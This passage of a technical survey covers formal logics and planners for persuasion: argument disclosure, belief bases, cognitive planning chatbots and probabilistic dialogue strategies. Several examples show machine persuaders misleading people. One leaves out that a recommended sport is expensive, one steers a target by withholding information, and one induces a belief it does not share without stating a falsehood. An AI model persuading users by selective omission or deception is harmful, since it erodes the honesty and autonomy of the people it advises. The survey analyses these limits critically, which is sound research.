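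Every formula that contains a disclosure reduces to one that doesn't, so a complete set of axioms for the language without disclosures can be extended to the whole language. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel prove soundness and completeness for both languages. Disclosure also avoids the problem that the announcement about the dog caused for Zoe, because it changes which arguments the agents have in each situation without deleting any situations.

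The language has no formula for an argument's justification status. It can express that, after the adviser discloses c and e, the student will have either only a, b, c and e, or all five arguments. The modeller must work out separately that a has the status "in" under both sets.

### How good the persuader's beliefs must be

Under the axiom about missing arguments, a persuader can have knowledge in these models only if they have every argument the target has. Suppose the student has an objection that the adviser has never come across. By the axiom, the adviser falsely believes that she doesn't have it, and so cannot be described as having knowledge. Likewise, the student could have knowledge only if she had all of the adviser's arguments, in which case the adviser could tell her nothing new. So whenever a disclosure changes a target's mind, the target must have wrongly believed that the persuader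 had no arguments beyond the target's own.

Because knowledge is hard to obtain, Proietti and Yuste-Ginel look for a condition under which belief is enough. The target may have arguments that the persuader doesn't believe the target has. If none of these attacks any of the target's other arguments after the disclosure, they claim, then a set that is persuasive from the persuader's perspective is persuasive in fact. The reasoning is that a's status depends only on arguments that attack it directly or through a chain of attacks, so unsuspected arguments that attack nothing in the chain cannot affect it.

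This condition does not rule out the opposite mistake. Suppose the student has d, and the adviser is aware of that but wrongly believes she has also heard how short the classes are. The adviser therefore mentions only the yoga. The adviser is aware of every argument she has, so the condition holds, yet d defeats c and she stays away. The claim is correct if the persuader must also never consider it possible that the target has an argument that she in fact lacks.

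### Targets who hear an argument and doubt it

The 2019 account assumes a credulous target, who adds every disclosed argument to their own. Such a target can still reject an argument. Ines, who has the exam objection, adds the argument about yoga but labels it out. But a target who has no counterargument must label the new argument in, however far-fetched it is, so the detective has to accept the suspect's reply about the twin. The definition allows the suspect to mislead her with this reply, even though he knows about Venice and labels the reply out himself.

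When Proietti and Yuste-Ginel presented the work in Porto in October 2019, they listed the target's credulity among the assumptions still to be dropped. They suggested studying a more sceptical hearer who, on receiving an argument, privately learns another that attacks it. For instance, mentioning yoga might remind a student of her exams. An adviser who thinks this possible is in much the same position as one who doesn't know whether she already had the objection, so disclosing c and e together is again the safe choice.

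*Dynamic epistemic logics for abstract argumentation* (Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, 2021) develops a more general logic that covers different levels of trust in a source. It uses event models, a standard tool of dynamic epistemic logic, to represent an utterance as several possible events, such as the target adding the argument or ignoring it. An agent can be unsure which event took place. The more general logic has much higher computational complexity.

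The newer language can also express justification status. A modeller can build a formula that means "the target strongly accepts a" from basic formulas for "a attacks b" and "a belongs to set number k". But the newer definition of justification status uses preferred labellings instead of complete ones, so a suspect with two contradictory witnesses now achieves strong acceptance rather than weak. A persuader who needs strong acceptance would therefore fail by the 2019 definition and succeed by the 2021 one with the same disclosure.

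### Attacks that the target does not see

The 2019 account also assumes that agents agree on which arguments attack which, so anyone who has both c and d recognises that d attacks c. Ines and Karl could not share such a framework, because they disagree about whether the yoga argument attacks the exam objection. The 2021 logic relaxes this assumption by letting the attacks differ between situations. An agent can then be certain that b fails without knowing whether c or d attacks it.

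Herzig and Yuste Ginel, in *Multi-Agent Abstract Argumentation Frameworks With Incomplete Knowledge of Attacks* (2021), instead assume that every agent has all the arguments but knows only some of the attacks between them. This can easily happen in practice, since speakers leave premises unstated and listeners with limited reasoning ability miss conflicts. Agents argue by pointing out attacks, which then become common knowledge, and they may point out only attacks they know to hold. The model represents which attacks each agent knows, which attacks each agent knows that another knows, and which attacks are public.

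One example is a debate about Covid-19. The proposal (a) is that everybody should wear at least a surgical mask. One objection is that there aren't enough surgical masks (b), and the answer is that home-made masks can replace them (c). Another objection is that surgical masks don't protect the wearer from infection (b′), and the answer is that they stop the wearer from infecting others (c′). The persuader knows that each objection attacks a and that each answer attacks its objection. Given these attacks, a should be accepted, but the persuader dishonestly wants it rejected in the public debate. The target knows only that c attacks b, and the persuader knows that the target knows this.

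If the persuader raises the shortage of masks, the target can reply that home-made ones will do. The persuader therefore does better to point out that b′ attacks a. If the target hasn't noticed that c′ answers b′, she has no reply, and a is publicly rejected. The persuader cannot be certain of this outcome, but announces only what they know to be true.

In this model, agents can overlook attacks but cannot perceive attacks that don't exist. The model can therefore represent Ines as having missed that the yoga argument also attacks her objection, but it cannot represent her and Karl as disagreeing when neither has missed anything.

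### Persuasion that removes arguments

In all these systems, disclosure only adds to what the target has. *Abstract Argumentation / Persuasion / Dynamics* (Arisaka and Satoh, 2018) also lets persuasion remove arguments. Its frameworks contain both attacks and persuasion acts. In a persuasion act, one argument either induces an agent to adopt another argument or *converts* the agent, who then replaces one argument with another. At any moment, only some arguments are visible. These form an ordinary Dung framework, and each persuasion act leads from one such framework to the next.

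In one example, Mrs Y suggests buying Elma a Hello Kitty shoulder bag. Mr Z argues that they should get a piano, which may convert Mrs Y to a plan to visit a music shop. Mr X's argument that Elma doesn't like the music attacks Mr Z's. Whether Mr Z can convert Mrs Y depends on a *reference set* of arguments available for defence. A persuasion act is possible only if no visible argument in this set attacks the argument behind the act. Mrs Y therefore keeps to the bag if the set includes Mr X's argument, but otherwise Mr Z may convert her.

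Several acts can compete for the same target. For example, Alice is at London Bridge, waiting to have dinner with Bob. Tom phones to say that her brother urgently wants to see her at a bar in Camden, and Katie tells her that she has left her laptop at a library the day before a presentation. Either act can convert Alice from dinner to a new plan, but once one has done so, the other no longer can, because she has already dropped the dinner plan. If both acts happen at once, then under the definitions she ends up with both new plans.

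Because the order of events matters, Arisaka and Satoh use computation tree logic, which computer scientists use to reason about programs that can run in more than one way. In this logic, AF φ means that φ eventually holds however events unfold, and EF φ means that φ eventually holds in at least one course of events. A modeller can check whether a set of arguments will become permanently acceptable whatever order the acts occur in. A debate may never settle. In one framework of four arguments, for example, the participants can keep dropping and readopting the same arguments forever.

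Conversion and disclosure can leave the target in different positions later. When the adviser tells Nadia about the yoga, her worry about stress is out, but it remains among her arguments. If she then realises that her exams leave no time for classes, the yoga argument fails and the worry returns, so a is out again. If the yoga argument had converted her, she would have dropped the worry. Realising that she had no time for classes would still defeat the yoga argument, but nothing would attack a, so she would stay in the programme.

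Arisaka and Satoh's frameworks do not explain why conversion happens. As in AGn, the modeller stipulates the effect, here that the case for a piano replaces the bag with a trip to the music shop. The frameworks also contain no beliefs about the target. A modeller can work out what happens with or without Mr X's argument in the reference set. But the framework cannot represent Mr Z as unsure whether the argument is in the set, so it does not help him decide what to say to Mrs Y.

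## Planning speech acts from a target's beliefs and implications

Dung's frameworks treat each argument as a unit, so a persuader using them can only disclose arguments that somebody has already put together. If the model instead contains the target's individual beliefs, including implications, the persuader can look for facts that, combined with those implications, lead to the persuasion goal. The implications are if-then rules that the target believes, whereas in some other systems such rules are conditions the listener sets for accepting a declaration. In *A Simple Framework for Cognitive Planning* (2021), Fernandez Davila, Longin and colleagues showed how a program could do this search. They call the task cognitive planning because the goal can be an intention as well as a belief.

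### Explicit and implicit belief

The underlying logic, which Emiliano Lorini published in 2018 and 2020, gives every agent a belief base, a list of formulas. It distinguishes two kinds of belief, written here for the target t:

- △ₜα is true when α is in the target's belief base. The target then *explicitly* believes α.
- □ₜφ is true when φ holds in every situation that satisfies all the formulas in the target's base. The target then *implicitly* believes φ.

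Suppose the target's base contains "the pool opens at six" and "if the pool opens at six, I can swim before work". She implicitly believes that she can swim before work. She explicitly believes it only if the base also contains "I can swim before work".

Implicit belief works like the ordinary operator B, except that the modeller does not have to specify which situations the agent considers possible, because the agent's base determines them. A base can also contain formulas about other bases. For example, △ₚ△ₜα is true when the persuader explicitly believes that the target explicitly believes α.

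Reasoning in the full logic takes a lot of computation, so the planner uses a fragment in which only the persuader, a machine, has implicit beliefs, and these cannot be nested inside one another. The target is a person with only explicit beliefs. For her to draw a conclusion, the modeller must write the inference as a rule, such as "if she explicitly believes that tennis is moderately dangerous, she explicitly believes that it is not very dangerous".

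### Statements and plans

The formula [+ₚα]φ is true when φ holds after the persuader adds α to its own belief base. Informing the target that α is true is then

inform(α) = +ₚ△ₜα

When the machine speaks, it adds "the target believes α" to its own belief base. The definition does not refer to the target's actual belief base. Fernandez Davila and colleagues argue that a planner needs only the effects on its own beliefs, and they assume that the machine believes the target trusts its judgement. A correct plan therefore guarantees only that the machine will believe it has succeeded.

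A planning problem consists of Σ, the information the machine starts with, a list of statements it may make, and a goal G. Each statement has a precondition. A solution is a sequence of statements ε₁, …, εₖ such that

Σ ⊨ ⟨⟨ε₁⟩⟩ … ⟨⟨εₖ⟩⟩ □ₚG

Here ⟨⟨ε⟩⟩φ means that the precondition of ε holds and φ is true after ε. The whole line means that whenever the machine believes everything in Σ, it can make the statements in this order and will then believe that G is true.

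### A machine recommends a sport

In the paper's example, a doctor has told a woman to exercise, and the machine helps her choose among eight sports. She wants a sport on land, of medium intensity and not exclusively indoor. If it is expensive, she also wants to be able to practise it both alone and in a team. The goal is for her to form a potential intention to take up one of the sports. To do so, she must explicitly believe that the sport is ideal for her, and her explicit beliefs must show that it satisfies each of her desires.

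The machine's solution has six statements:

1. Tennis is moderately dangerous.
2. It takes place on land.
3. Its intensity is medium.
4. People play it both indoors and outdoors.
5. People play it both alone and in teams.
6. Tennis is ideal for you.

The preconditions determine much of this order. The machine must mention the danger before any other property, and it may call a sport ideal only once it believes that she has a justification for choosing it. It may state only what it believes. The fourth statement satisfies her wish for a sport that is not exclusively indoor through the rule that if she believes a sport has one value for a property, she believes it does not have the others.

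The machine's data lists tennis as expensive, but the plan omits this. Her only desire about cost is that an expensive sport should suit both individuals and teams, and the fifth statement satisfies that desire whatever tennis costs. The omission is harmless if the machine has a complete record of her desires. If she had forgotten to mention a tight budget, she would agree to tennis without learning that it is expensive.

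Soccer also satisfies all four desires, and the persuader could recommend it with a plan of the same length. The goal only requires that she choose some sport. Fernandez Davila and colleagues suggest ordering the sports and trying to solve the problem for each in turn. The order then determines which sport the persuader recommends.

### Checking a plan with a propositional solver

To test a candidate plan, the planner checks whether the machine could believe everything in Σ and the plan still fail. If that is impossible, the plan works. Fernandez Davila and colleagues translate this check into propositional logic, so that a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that make a formula true, can carry it out. The translation has four steps:

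1. Remove the statements. For example, [+ₚα]□ₚβ becomes □ₚ(α → β), because the machine will believe β after learning α exactly when it already believes that α implies β.
2. Move negations inwards, so that "the machine does not believe α" becomes "the machine considers ¬α possible".
3. Replace each explicit belief, such as △ₜα, with a new atomic formula. If the belief is the machine's own, add that α holds in every situation the machine considers possible.
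4. Number the situations and give each its own copy of every atomic formula, so that "the machine believes β" becomes "β is true in situation 0 if the machine considers it possible, and in situation 1 if the machine considers it possible", and so on.

The number of situations needed grows only with the length of the formula, so the translation stays reasonably small. Satisfiability in the fragment is therefore NP-complete, as in propositional logic, whereas the full logic is PSPACE-hard.

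Finding a plan is probably harder than checking one. Adding the same belief twice has no effect, so no plan needs more steps than there are statements on the list. An algorithm can therefore guess a plan and check it with a single call to a SAT solver, which puts the problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ. *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication* (Lorini, 2024) describes the problem as complete for that class, meaning that it is also at least as hard as any other problem in it, but the 2021 proof establishes only membership. Planning is still much easier here than with event models, where no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists, even for some very simple models.

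Fernandez Davila, Longin and colleagues (2022), in *An Implemented System for Cognitive Planning*, built the sport adviser as a chatbot. Its planner tries each statement alone, then every pair, and so on. With eight sports to choose from, it found six-statement plans in about four seconds. At the reported average of 66 milliseconds per candidate, it could test only about 60 candidates in that time. Eight sports with six properties and one verdict each give 56 possible statements, and there are more than 32 million ways to choose six of them, so the planner can have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible plans. Taking one sport at a time would leave seven statements and at most 127 sets to try for each sport. Fernandez, Longin and colleagues (2022), in *An introduction to cognitive planning*, use quantified formulas, which can cover all candidate plans at once.

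### Asking before telling

The chatbot collects the person's desires before it plans and cannot respond to what she says afterwards. Lorini, Sabouret and colleagues make questions part of the plan in *Cognitive Planning in Motivational Interviewing*. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that helps people notice conflicts between what they want and what they do. When the machine asks "Do you think that α?", it adds △ₜα to its base if the person says yes and ¬△ₜα if she says no. A *strong* plan is a series of questions that lets the machine reach its goal whatever she answers. A *weak* plan only has to work if she answers yes every time.

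In the example, the machine's goal is that, if the person doesn't practise a sport, she realises that this conflicts with her desires. It first asks only whether she practises one, which is a weak plan because a "yes" would make the goal trivially true. She says no, so the machine plans again and asks whether she wants to be in good health, spends much time commuting and works in an office. She says yes to all three. The machine then tells her that her commute and office work make her lifestyle sedentary. Finally, it tells her that, because of this, she will not be in good health unless she practises a sport. The last statement depends on the one before it, since the machine may make it only if it believes that she considers her lifestyle sedentary.

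Lorini and colleagues also distinguish two ways of making a claim. When the machine says "I think that α is true", it adds △ₜ△ₚα, so the target needs to trust only its sincerity. When it says "α is true", it adds △ₜα, so she must also trust its judgement.

### Arguments as reasons for a belief

The planner's fragment can express that a target believes something, but a modeller must define separately what counts as her justification. In 2025, Lorini, in *An Epistemic Theory of Deductive Arguments*, gave a general definition using a third kind of belief. He calls □ᵢ *plain* implicit belief and adds *focused* implicit belief, □ᵢ^X φ, which is true when φ follows from those formulas in agent i's base that belong to the set X. A set X is then an argument for φ, written Argᵢ(X, φ), when:

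- agent i explicitly believes every formula in X;
- φ follows from X;
- X is consistent;
- φ does not follow from any smaller part of X.

In Lorini's example, Ann's bicycle has a flat tyre. She explicitly believes that her husband Bob believes the tyre is flat, and that if he believes this he will fix it. But she also explicitly believes that Bob thinks she doesn't want to cycle to work, and that if he thinks this he won't fix the tyre. Her belief base is inconsistent, so under plain implicit belief she believes everything. Focused belief separates the argument that Bob will fix the tyre from the argument that he won't, and gives her no argument for unrelated claims.

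Bob has his own argument, whose conclusion is that Ann believes he will fix the tyre. He is aware of her first two beliefs but not the other two, so he has no reason to think she needs reassuring.

Lorini connects these arguments with reasons for belief, which he defines using the maximal consistent subsets of a base. These are the consistent sets of its formulas that would become inconsistent if any other formula from the base were added. An agent has a *substantive reason* to believe φ if φ follows from at least one of these subsets and is not already true in every situation that the agents' common knowledge allows. Lorini proves that an agent has a substantive reason to believe φ exactly when the agent has an argument for φ. Ann's base has four maximal consistent subsets, each of which leaves out one of the four beliefs just listed. Two of them imply that Bob will fix the tyre, and the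 other two imply that he won't. Ann therefore has reasons on both sides, and the theory does not compare their strength.

The premises of these arguments are visible, so a program could also work out which arguments attack which, whereas Dung's frameworks rely on the modeller to specify the attacks. Lorini leaves computing the attacks, and using the theory in persuasive dialogue, to future work. He proves that the logic is sound and complete, but reasoning in it is much harder than in the planner's fragment.

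### Two possible belief bases

In this made-up example, let r be "the pool opens at six", s "I can swim before work", and g "swimming will fit into my week". The persuader wants the target to believe g. The target's belief base is either {r → s, s → g} or {r → s}, and the persuader doesn't know which. For brevity, the example uses the full logic, in which the target also has implicit beliefs.

| Statements | If her base is {r → s, s → g} | If her base is {r → s} |
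|---|---|---|
| r | s and g follow | s follows, but g does not |
| s → g | g does not follow | g does not follow |
| r and s → g | g follows | g follows |

Stating r alone fails with the second base because her beliefs still allow that she can swim before work but can't fit it into her week. Stating both r and s → g works with either base. The persuader could also first ask her whether she believes s → g, or use probabilities for the two bases to decide whether to risk stating r alone.

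An honest persuader must believe whatever it states. Suppose it believes r and r → s, and therefore s. If it also believes s → g, it must believe g, so it can honestly state s → g only if it believes g itself. Conversely, if it believes g, it implicitly believes s → g, because in this logic "if s then g" is true whenever g is.

With the first base, r is enough, and the target supplies s → g from her own beliefs. A persuader that expects her to give up swimming after a week can therefore lead her to believe g without saying anything it disbelieves. The preconditions in the sport example prevent this persuader from misstating its own beliefs, but not from deceiving her.

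The persuader could also simply state g, because the planner assumes that the target believes what she hears. The sport adviser cannot do this, because it must give a justification before its verdict. A modeller could impose a similar requirement here using Lorini's definition, by making the goal Argₜ({r, r → s, s → g}, g). Requiring only that she has *some* argument for g would not be enough, because once she has heard g, the set {g} is itself an argument for g, as trivial as the "p, therefore p" that Black had to accept in Prakken's example.

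### When the target believes the opposite

Suppose the target thinks the pool opens at eight, so her base is {¬r, r → s, s → g}. If the persuader says r and she adds it without removing ¬r, her base contains both. No situation satisfies both, so she implicitly believes everything, as Zoe did after the announcement about the dog. The test for g succeeds, but a test for ¬g would succeed too.

The same mistake is harder to notice in the planner's fragment, because the translation treats △ₜr and △ₜ¬r as unrelated atomic formulas, so the machine's own base stays consistent. If the woman already thought tennis was very dangerous, the machine would conclude that she now believed it to be both very and moderately dangerous, and would still recommend it.

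Arguments in Lorini's sense describe her position better. She has an argument for g, an argument {¬r} against one of its premises, and no argument for ¬g. But these arguments don't determine whether she will give up r or ¬r. That requires belief *revision*, which removes old beliefs that conflict with new ones, whereas the 2021 planner can only add beliefs.

Lorini and colleagues' interviewer has a revision rule for its own base, which it uses when an answer contradicts what it had assumed. The rule divides a base into core beliefs, which never change, and mutable ones. If new information contradicts the core, the agent rejects it. Otherwise the agent accepts it and considers every largest possible set of mutable beliefs that is consistent with it and the core. The agent keeps only the mutable beliefs that are in all of these sets. Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2021), in *Multi-Agent Belief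 Base Revision*, study a similar operation for several agents, each with a base of this kind. Applying the interviewer's rule to the target gives these results when she hears r:

| Her beliefs beforehand | Her beliefs afterwards | Does g follow? |
|---|---|---|
| r → s, s → g and ¬r, all mutable | r, r → s, s → g | Yes |
| The same, but ¬r is core | Unchanged | No |
| r → s, s → g and ¬g, all mutable | r | No |
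| The same, but r → s and s → g are core | r, r → s, s → g | Yes |

In the third row, she can restore consistency by dropping any one of her three beliefs. Each belief is dropped in one of these options, so she loses all three. The persuader has made her doubt ¬g, but she has also lost the implications the persuader was relying on. To predict the effect of r, the persuader must know what she believes and which beliefs she would rather keep. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) continues the research on revision in planning.

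### Consequences that people do not draw

In the two-base example, the persuader counts as successful once g follows from the target's beliefs. Like the model of Zoe, this example assumes *logical omniscience*, which means believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. A common objection is that a real target might believe r, r → s and s → g without ever inferring g.

A model can represent this by distinguishing explicit from implicit belief. In the sport example, the first five statements give the woman all the information she needs to infer that tennis is ideal for her. None of the rules makes her draw that inference, so the machine adds the sixth statement.

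But explicit belief without any inference rules makes her reason too little. If her base contains "r and s" as a single formula, she does not explicitly believe r. The modeller has to decide which inferences to add, and the interviewing paper shows how hard it is to choose a realistic set. Its rules let her infer s and then g from r, r → s and s → g. They do not let her infer ¬r from r → s and ¬s, or combine the two implications into r → g before she learns r. Yet they do not limit the number of steps, so she would follow a chain of fifty implications as easily as one of two.

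The rules also fill her base with trivial beliefs, such as "if I am stressed and I commute, then I commute". The example has ten basic statements and their negations, and she explicitly believes that each of these twenty follows from every set that contains it. Each belongs to 2¹⁹ sets, which gives her 20 × 2¹⁹ explicit beliefs, more than ten million, before the conversation starts. Focused belief does not solve the problem either, because it limits which premises an agent uses but not how far the agent reasons from them.

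The persuader can therefore use the distinction to see that a conclusion may need stating, but not to predict where a particular person will stop reasoning. Lorini acknowledges that biases and imperfect rationality vary too much between people to specify easily in advance, and that a person's attitudes are hard to discover unless she reveals them. He suggests that machines learn part of the model from observation. For example, a program could record when its user cycles to work and learn that she prefers the bicycle on dry days that are not too hot. To learn which inferences she makes, it would also need evidence of how she reasons.

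Without that evidence, a cautious persuader can state s and g as well as r. This adds only two sentences, but the persuader no longer leaves the last step to the target, and an honest persuader must believe g before saying it.

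## Planning a dialogue when the target's beliefs are uncertain

In the swimming-pool example, the persuader had two candidate belief bases for the target and looked for statements that worked with both. If it also had a probability for each candidate, it could look for the statements most likely to work. *Automated planning of simple persuasion dialogues* (Black, Coles and Bernardini, 2014) describes such a persuader and uses a general-purpose planning program to do the search.

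The persuader opens by stating its persuasion goal, which the paper calls the topic. It then asserts one or more of its own beliefs at each turn. After every turn the target adds what she has heard to her beliefs and honestly answers whether she now accepts the topic. A "yes" ends the dialogue in success. The persuader's model m gives each possible belief set K a probability m(K), and these probabilities sum to 1. A strategy is a sequence of assertions without repetitions, and its value is

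probability of success = the sum of m(K) over every K with which the target says "yes" at some point.

The target can use any rule to determine what she accepts, including Dung's labels or classical logic. The persuader must know that rule and be aware of every belief the target might hold. The model must also give the target's actual belief set a probability above zero.

A persuader in this setting can do as well by fixing its whole sequence of assertions in advance as by choosing each one after the target replies. It makes its third assertion, for example, only if the target has said "no" to the first two, so it can plan that assertion already knowing what the earlier replies must be.

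### Why the order of assertions matters

In this made-up example, an adviser wants a student to join a programme for giving up smoking. The adviser can truthfully tell her that there is a weekly group meeting (x) and that she can do everything alone at home (y). The adviser considers three belief sets possible for her.

| Belief set | Probability | Joins after x alone? | Joins after y alone? | Joins after hearing both? |
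|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1: she likes company | 0.5 | yes | no | yes |
| K2: she is shy and would feel obliged to attend a group | 0.3 | no | yes | no |
| K3: she likes company, but expects an empty room if people can stay at home | 0.2 | yes | no | no |

If the adviser starts with x, the student joins if her beliefs are K1 or K3, so the probability of success is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If her beliefs are K2, she refuses, and saying y afterwards doesn't persuade her because she already knows about the group. If the adviser starts with y, she joins at once only if her beliefs are K2. Saying x afterwards persuades her if her beliefs are K1, so the probability of success is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Saying x and y together persuades her only if her beliefs are K1, so the probability is 0.5.

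An adviser who always chose the assertion most likely to succeed immediately would start with x, which has a 0.7 chance of success against 0.3 for y. This would do worse overall, because starting with x ruins y for K2, which has probability 0.3, while starting with y ruins x only for K3, which has probability 0.2. No strategy has more than a 0.8 chance of success, because K2 needs y without x and K3 needs x without y.

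The shy student joins because the adviser stops before mentioning the group, which would have made her refuse. The dialogue ends with her "yes", so it counts as a success under the definition.

In an example from Black and colleagues, a persuader succeeds with probability 0.4 if it asserts two beliefs in the same turn and 0.8 if it asserts them in separate turns. For some targets, one belief undermines the other, so the persuader should hold the undermining belief back until it knows that the other has failed.

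### From a dialogue to a planning problem

Like the sport adviser's planner, a classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. But it needs an exact initial state, and here the persuader doesn't know what the target believes. Planning researchers sometimes look for a *conformant* plan, which works from every possible initial state, but the student example has none.

Black and colleagues solve this by putting the persuader's probabilities into the state, since the persuader does know those. A state lists each set of beliefs the target may now be reasoning with, its probability, and the probability that she has already said "yes". The planner then has two actions:

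- *Assert* adds a belief to every possible set and moves the probability along with it.
- *Target's turn* finds every set that makes the topic acceptable, adds its probability to the success total, and resets it to zero.

The table below shows the calculation for the adviser who says y and then x. Each K column gives the probability that the student started with that belief set and has not yet agreed.

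| After this action | K1 | K2 | K3 | Success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Assert y | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Target's turn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Assert x | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Target's turn | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Every action now has exactly one result, so a classical planner can handle the problem. Metric-FF, the planner used in the experiments, couldn't maximise the success total directly, so Black and colleagues wrote a small program that runs it repeatedly, first to find any plan with a total above zero, then to find one with a higher total than the last. For the student, it might find a plan with a total of 0.7 and then one with 0.8. If it then fails to find a plan above 0.8, that proves the 0.8 plan is optimal.

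### How large a problem the planner can solve

The experiments used artificial problems. The target's beliefs were equally likely to be any subset of the persuader's beliefs, and each subset had a 0.3 probability of being randomly selected as one that made the topic acceptable.

| Beliefs the persuader can assert | Possible belief sets | Seconds to find the best plan | Seconds to find it and prove it optimal |
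|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 32.5 | 70.2 |
| 9 | 512 | 1,220.1 | 2,464.5 |

Going from eight beliefs to nine raises the time from about one minute to about forty, partly because the number of strategies grows from just over a million to about fourteen million. Memory was a bigger obstacle than time. The figures leave out the work of deciding which sets make the topic acceptable, which can take a lot of computation. Each figure comes from a single random problem.

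The best plans for eight and nine beliefs succeeded with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.97. These figures overstate the effect of persuasion because, with random acceptability at 0.3, roughly three targets in ten accept the topic before the persuader has given any reason, and they count as successes. In a second series with eight beliefs, Black and colleagues varied the share of acceptable sets. When only 1.2% of the sets made the topic acceptable, the best plan succeeded with probability 0.26. The planner was slowest when the share was between about 10% and 25%. It was faster above that range because there are many good plans, and faster below it because it can quickly discard most of the hopeless ones.

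### Learning from a refusal

The persuader learns from each refusal. If the student still refuses after hearing y, she can't have K2. The persuader then rescales the other probabilities, as in Kooi's logic, which raises K1 from 0.5 to about 0.71 and K3 from 0.2 to about 0.29.

Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, examine when a persuader gains from such updates. They drop the probabilities and keep a plain list of belief sets that the target may have. They also fix the order of assertions, so that the model affects only the decision to give up. They compare three persuaders:

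- The *exhaustive* persuader ignores its model and continues until it has nothing left to assert.
- The *basic* persuader adds each assertion to every set on its list, and gives up when no set on the list could still lead to a "yes".
- The *smart* persuader does the same, but after each "no" it also deletes the sets with which the target would have said "yes".

If the target's actual belief set is on the initial list, all three succeed in the same cases. An honest target's answers never delete her own set from the list, so a persuader gives up only with good reason. The smart persuader's only advantage is that it may recognise earlier that it cannot succeed.

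The result changes when the adviser's list omits the student's actual beliefs. Suppose she has a fourth belief set, K4, which the adviser hasn't thought of. She likes company but wants to be able to miss a week, so she will join only after hearing both x and y. The adviser says x, and she refuses. A smart adviser deletes K1 and K3, because a student with either would have said yes. Only K2 remains, and y would no longer persuade a student with K2, so the adviser gives up, even though y would have persuaded her. A basic adviser still has K1 on the list, so the adviser continues with y and persuades her. This works only because the basic adviser overlooks that a student with K1 would already have agreed.

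Black and Hunter prove that this can happen, and that both updating persuaders can fail where the exhaustive one succeeds. In one of their cases, the list leaves out a belief that the target holds and the persuader does not. Without that belief, no assertion seems able to convince the target, so the basic and smart persuaders close the dialogue right after stating the topic, although a single assertion would have convinced her.

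On these results alone, the exhaustive persuader never does worse. But the model doesn't penalize long conversations, and a real student may lose patience with an adviser who won't stop. Because the order of assertions is fixed, the results also can't show the main use of an update, which is to choose a better next assertion. Black and Hunter leave that choice, and models with probabilities, to other work.

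### Targets who argue back

*Planning for Persuasion* (Black, Coles and Hampson, 2017) lets the target assert arguments of her own, which makes planning harder than if she could only say "yes" or "no". The persuader has probabilities for which arguments she has but no information about how she will use them, so it looks for a strategy that succeeds whatever she says. A strategy's value is the total probability of the possible targets against whom it is certain to succeed.

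The target may also build new arguments from what she hears. One of the paper's examples can be adapted to the smoking programme. The student may worry only about stress (probability 0.4), only about cost (0.5), or about both (0.1). The adviser can answer the worry about stress by mentioning the yoga classes, and the worry about cost by saying that unpaid volunteers run the programme. But once the student hears about the volunteers, she can infer that no trained teacher leads the yoga, and that argument defeats the adviser's reply about stress.

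| Strategy | Worried about stress | Worried about cost | Worried about both | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the yoga only | succeeds | fails | fails | 0.4 |
| Mention the yoga and the volunteers together | fails | succeeds | fails | 0.5 |
| Mention the yoga, then the volunteers if she still objects | succeeds | succeeds | fails | 0.9 |

The last row is what Black and colleagues call a *simple strategy*, a fixed sequence of moves that the persuader pauses whenever the persuader is ahead. A more flexible strategy could choose each move according to what the target had said, but with eight arguments there are about 10³⁰⁸ strategies in all and fewer than 95,000 simple ones, so the planner searches only the simple ones. For each target on the persuader's list, the planner tracks every dialogue that could have happened so far, and it counts that target's probability only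 when none of those dialogues leaves the persuader behind.

The test of success also differs from that of the 2014 dialogues, which ended when the target honestly said that she accepted the topic. Here, the topic must be acceptable given the arguments that the two sides have asserted. A student who didn't mention her worry about cost would therefore count as persuaded after the adviser mentioned the yoga, even though she might still stay at home.

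Black and colleagues compared the planner with a program that tried every simple strategy. They tested both on two especially difficult kinds of framework, rings and ladders, in which an argument that helps the persuader against one target can harm it against another. With nine arguments in a ring, the exhaustive program was faster. On a ladder of thirteen arguments with eight possible targets, the planner took about three and a half minutes on average and the exhaustive program about an hour. When the persuader knew nothing about which of the 64 possible sets of arguments the target had, neither program finished a problem of that size within an hour.

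The guarantees depended mainly on the framework. With thirteen arguments, they averaged 0.72 to 0.79 on ladders and 0.23 to 0.28 on rings. They fell when the target could draw inferences. On the smallest ring, for instance, the average dropped from 0.41 to 0.24 when she could derive up to two new arguments from what she heard. All these figures are lower bounds, because a target who isn't trying to defeat the persuader may never find a winning reply.

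Black and colleagues suggest that their method can handle debates of realistic size, citing a study of 19 online debates that averaged 11 arguments each. The claim is fair with respect to the number of arguments, but the method also requires the persuader to know in advance every argument the target could raise, which is harder to satisfy. If the target raises an argument that isn't in the model, the guarantee no longer holds. Daub (2018), in *Generating Policies for Persuasion Dialogues*, builds on the simple strategies to produce policies, which let the persuader react to the target's moves and update the model during the dialogue.

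### What the target expects of the persuader

To predict a reply, a persuader may need to know what the target believes about the persuader. Suppose Olga has an objection to Paul's claim about his car but thinks he can refute it. She may raise a different objection instead. If Paul considers only which objections she has, he may prepare for the wrong one.

*Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, 2013) uses recursive models to choose a persuader's moves. Each model contains the opponent's arguments and the opponent's own model of the persuader, which may contain a further model. The persuader searches for the move with the best expected outcome, assuming that the opponent also chooses well from its own point of view. The paper extends the basic version first by giving probabilities to alternative models, then by adding *virtual arguments*,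 which the persuader doesn't know but assumes the opponent has. In the paper's experiments, each extension improved the agent's results in dialogues.

Virtual arguments seem to only partly answer the worry about unforeseen objections. According to the 2017 planning paper, the persuader must specify which arguments a virtual argument attacks. A persuader can therefore allow for "some objection to the yoga that I haven't thought of", but not for an objection to an unknown part of its case. An ordinary model can represent a virtual argument by giving the target an argument that the persuader can't use.

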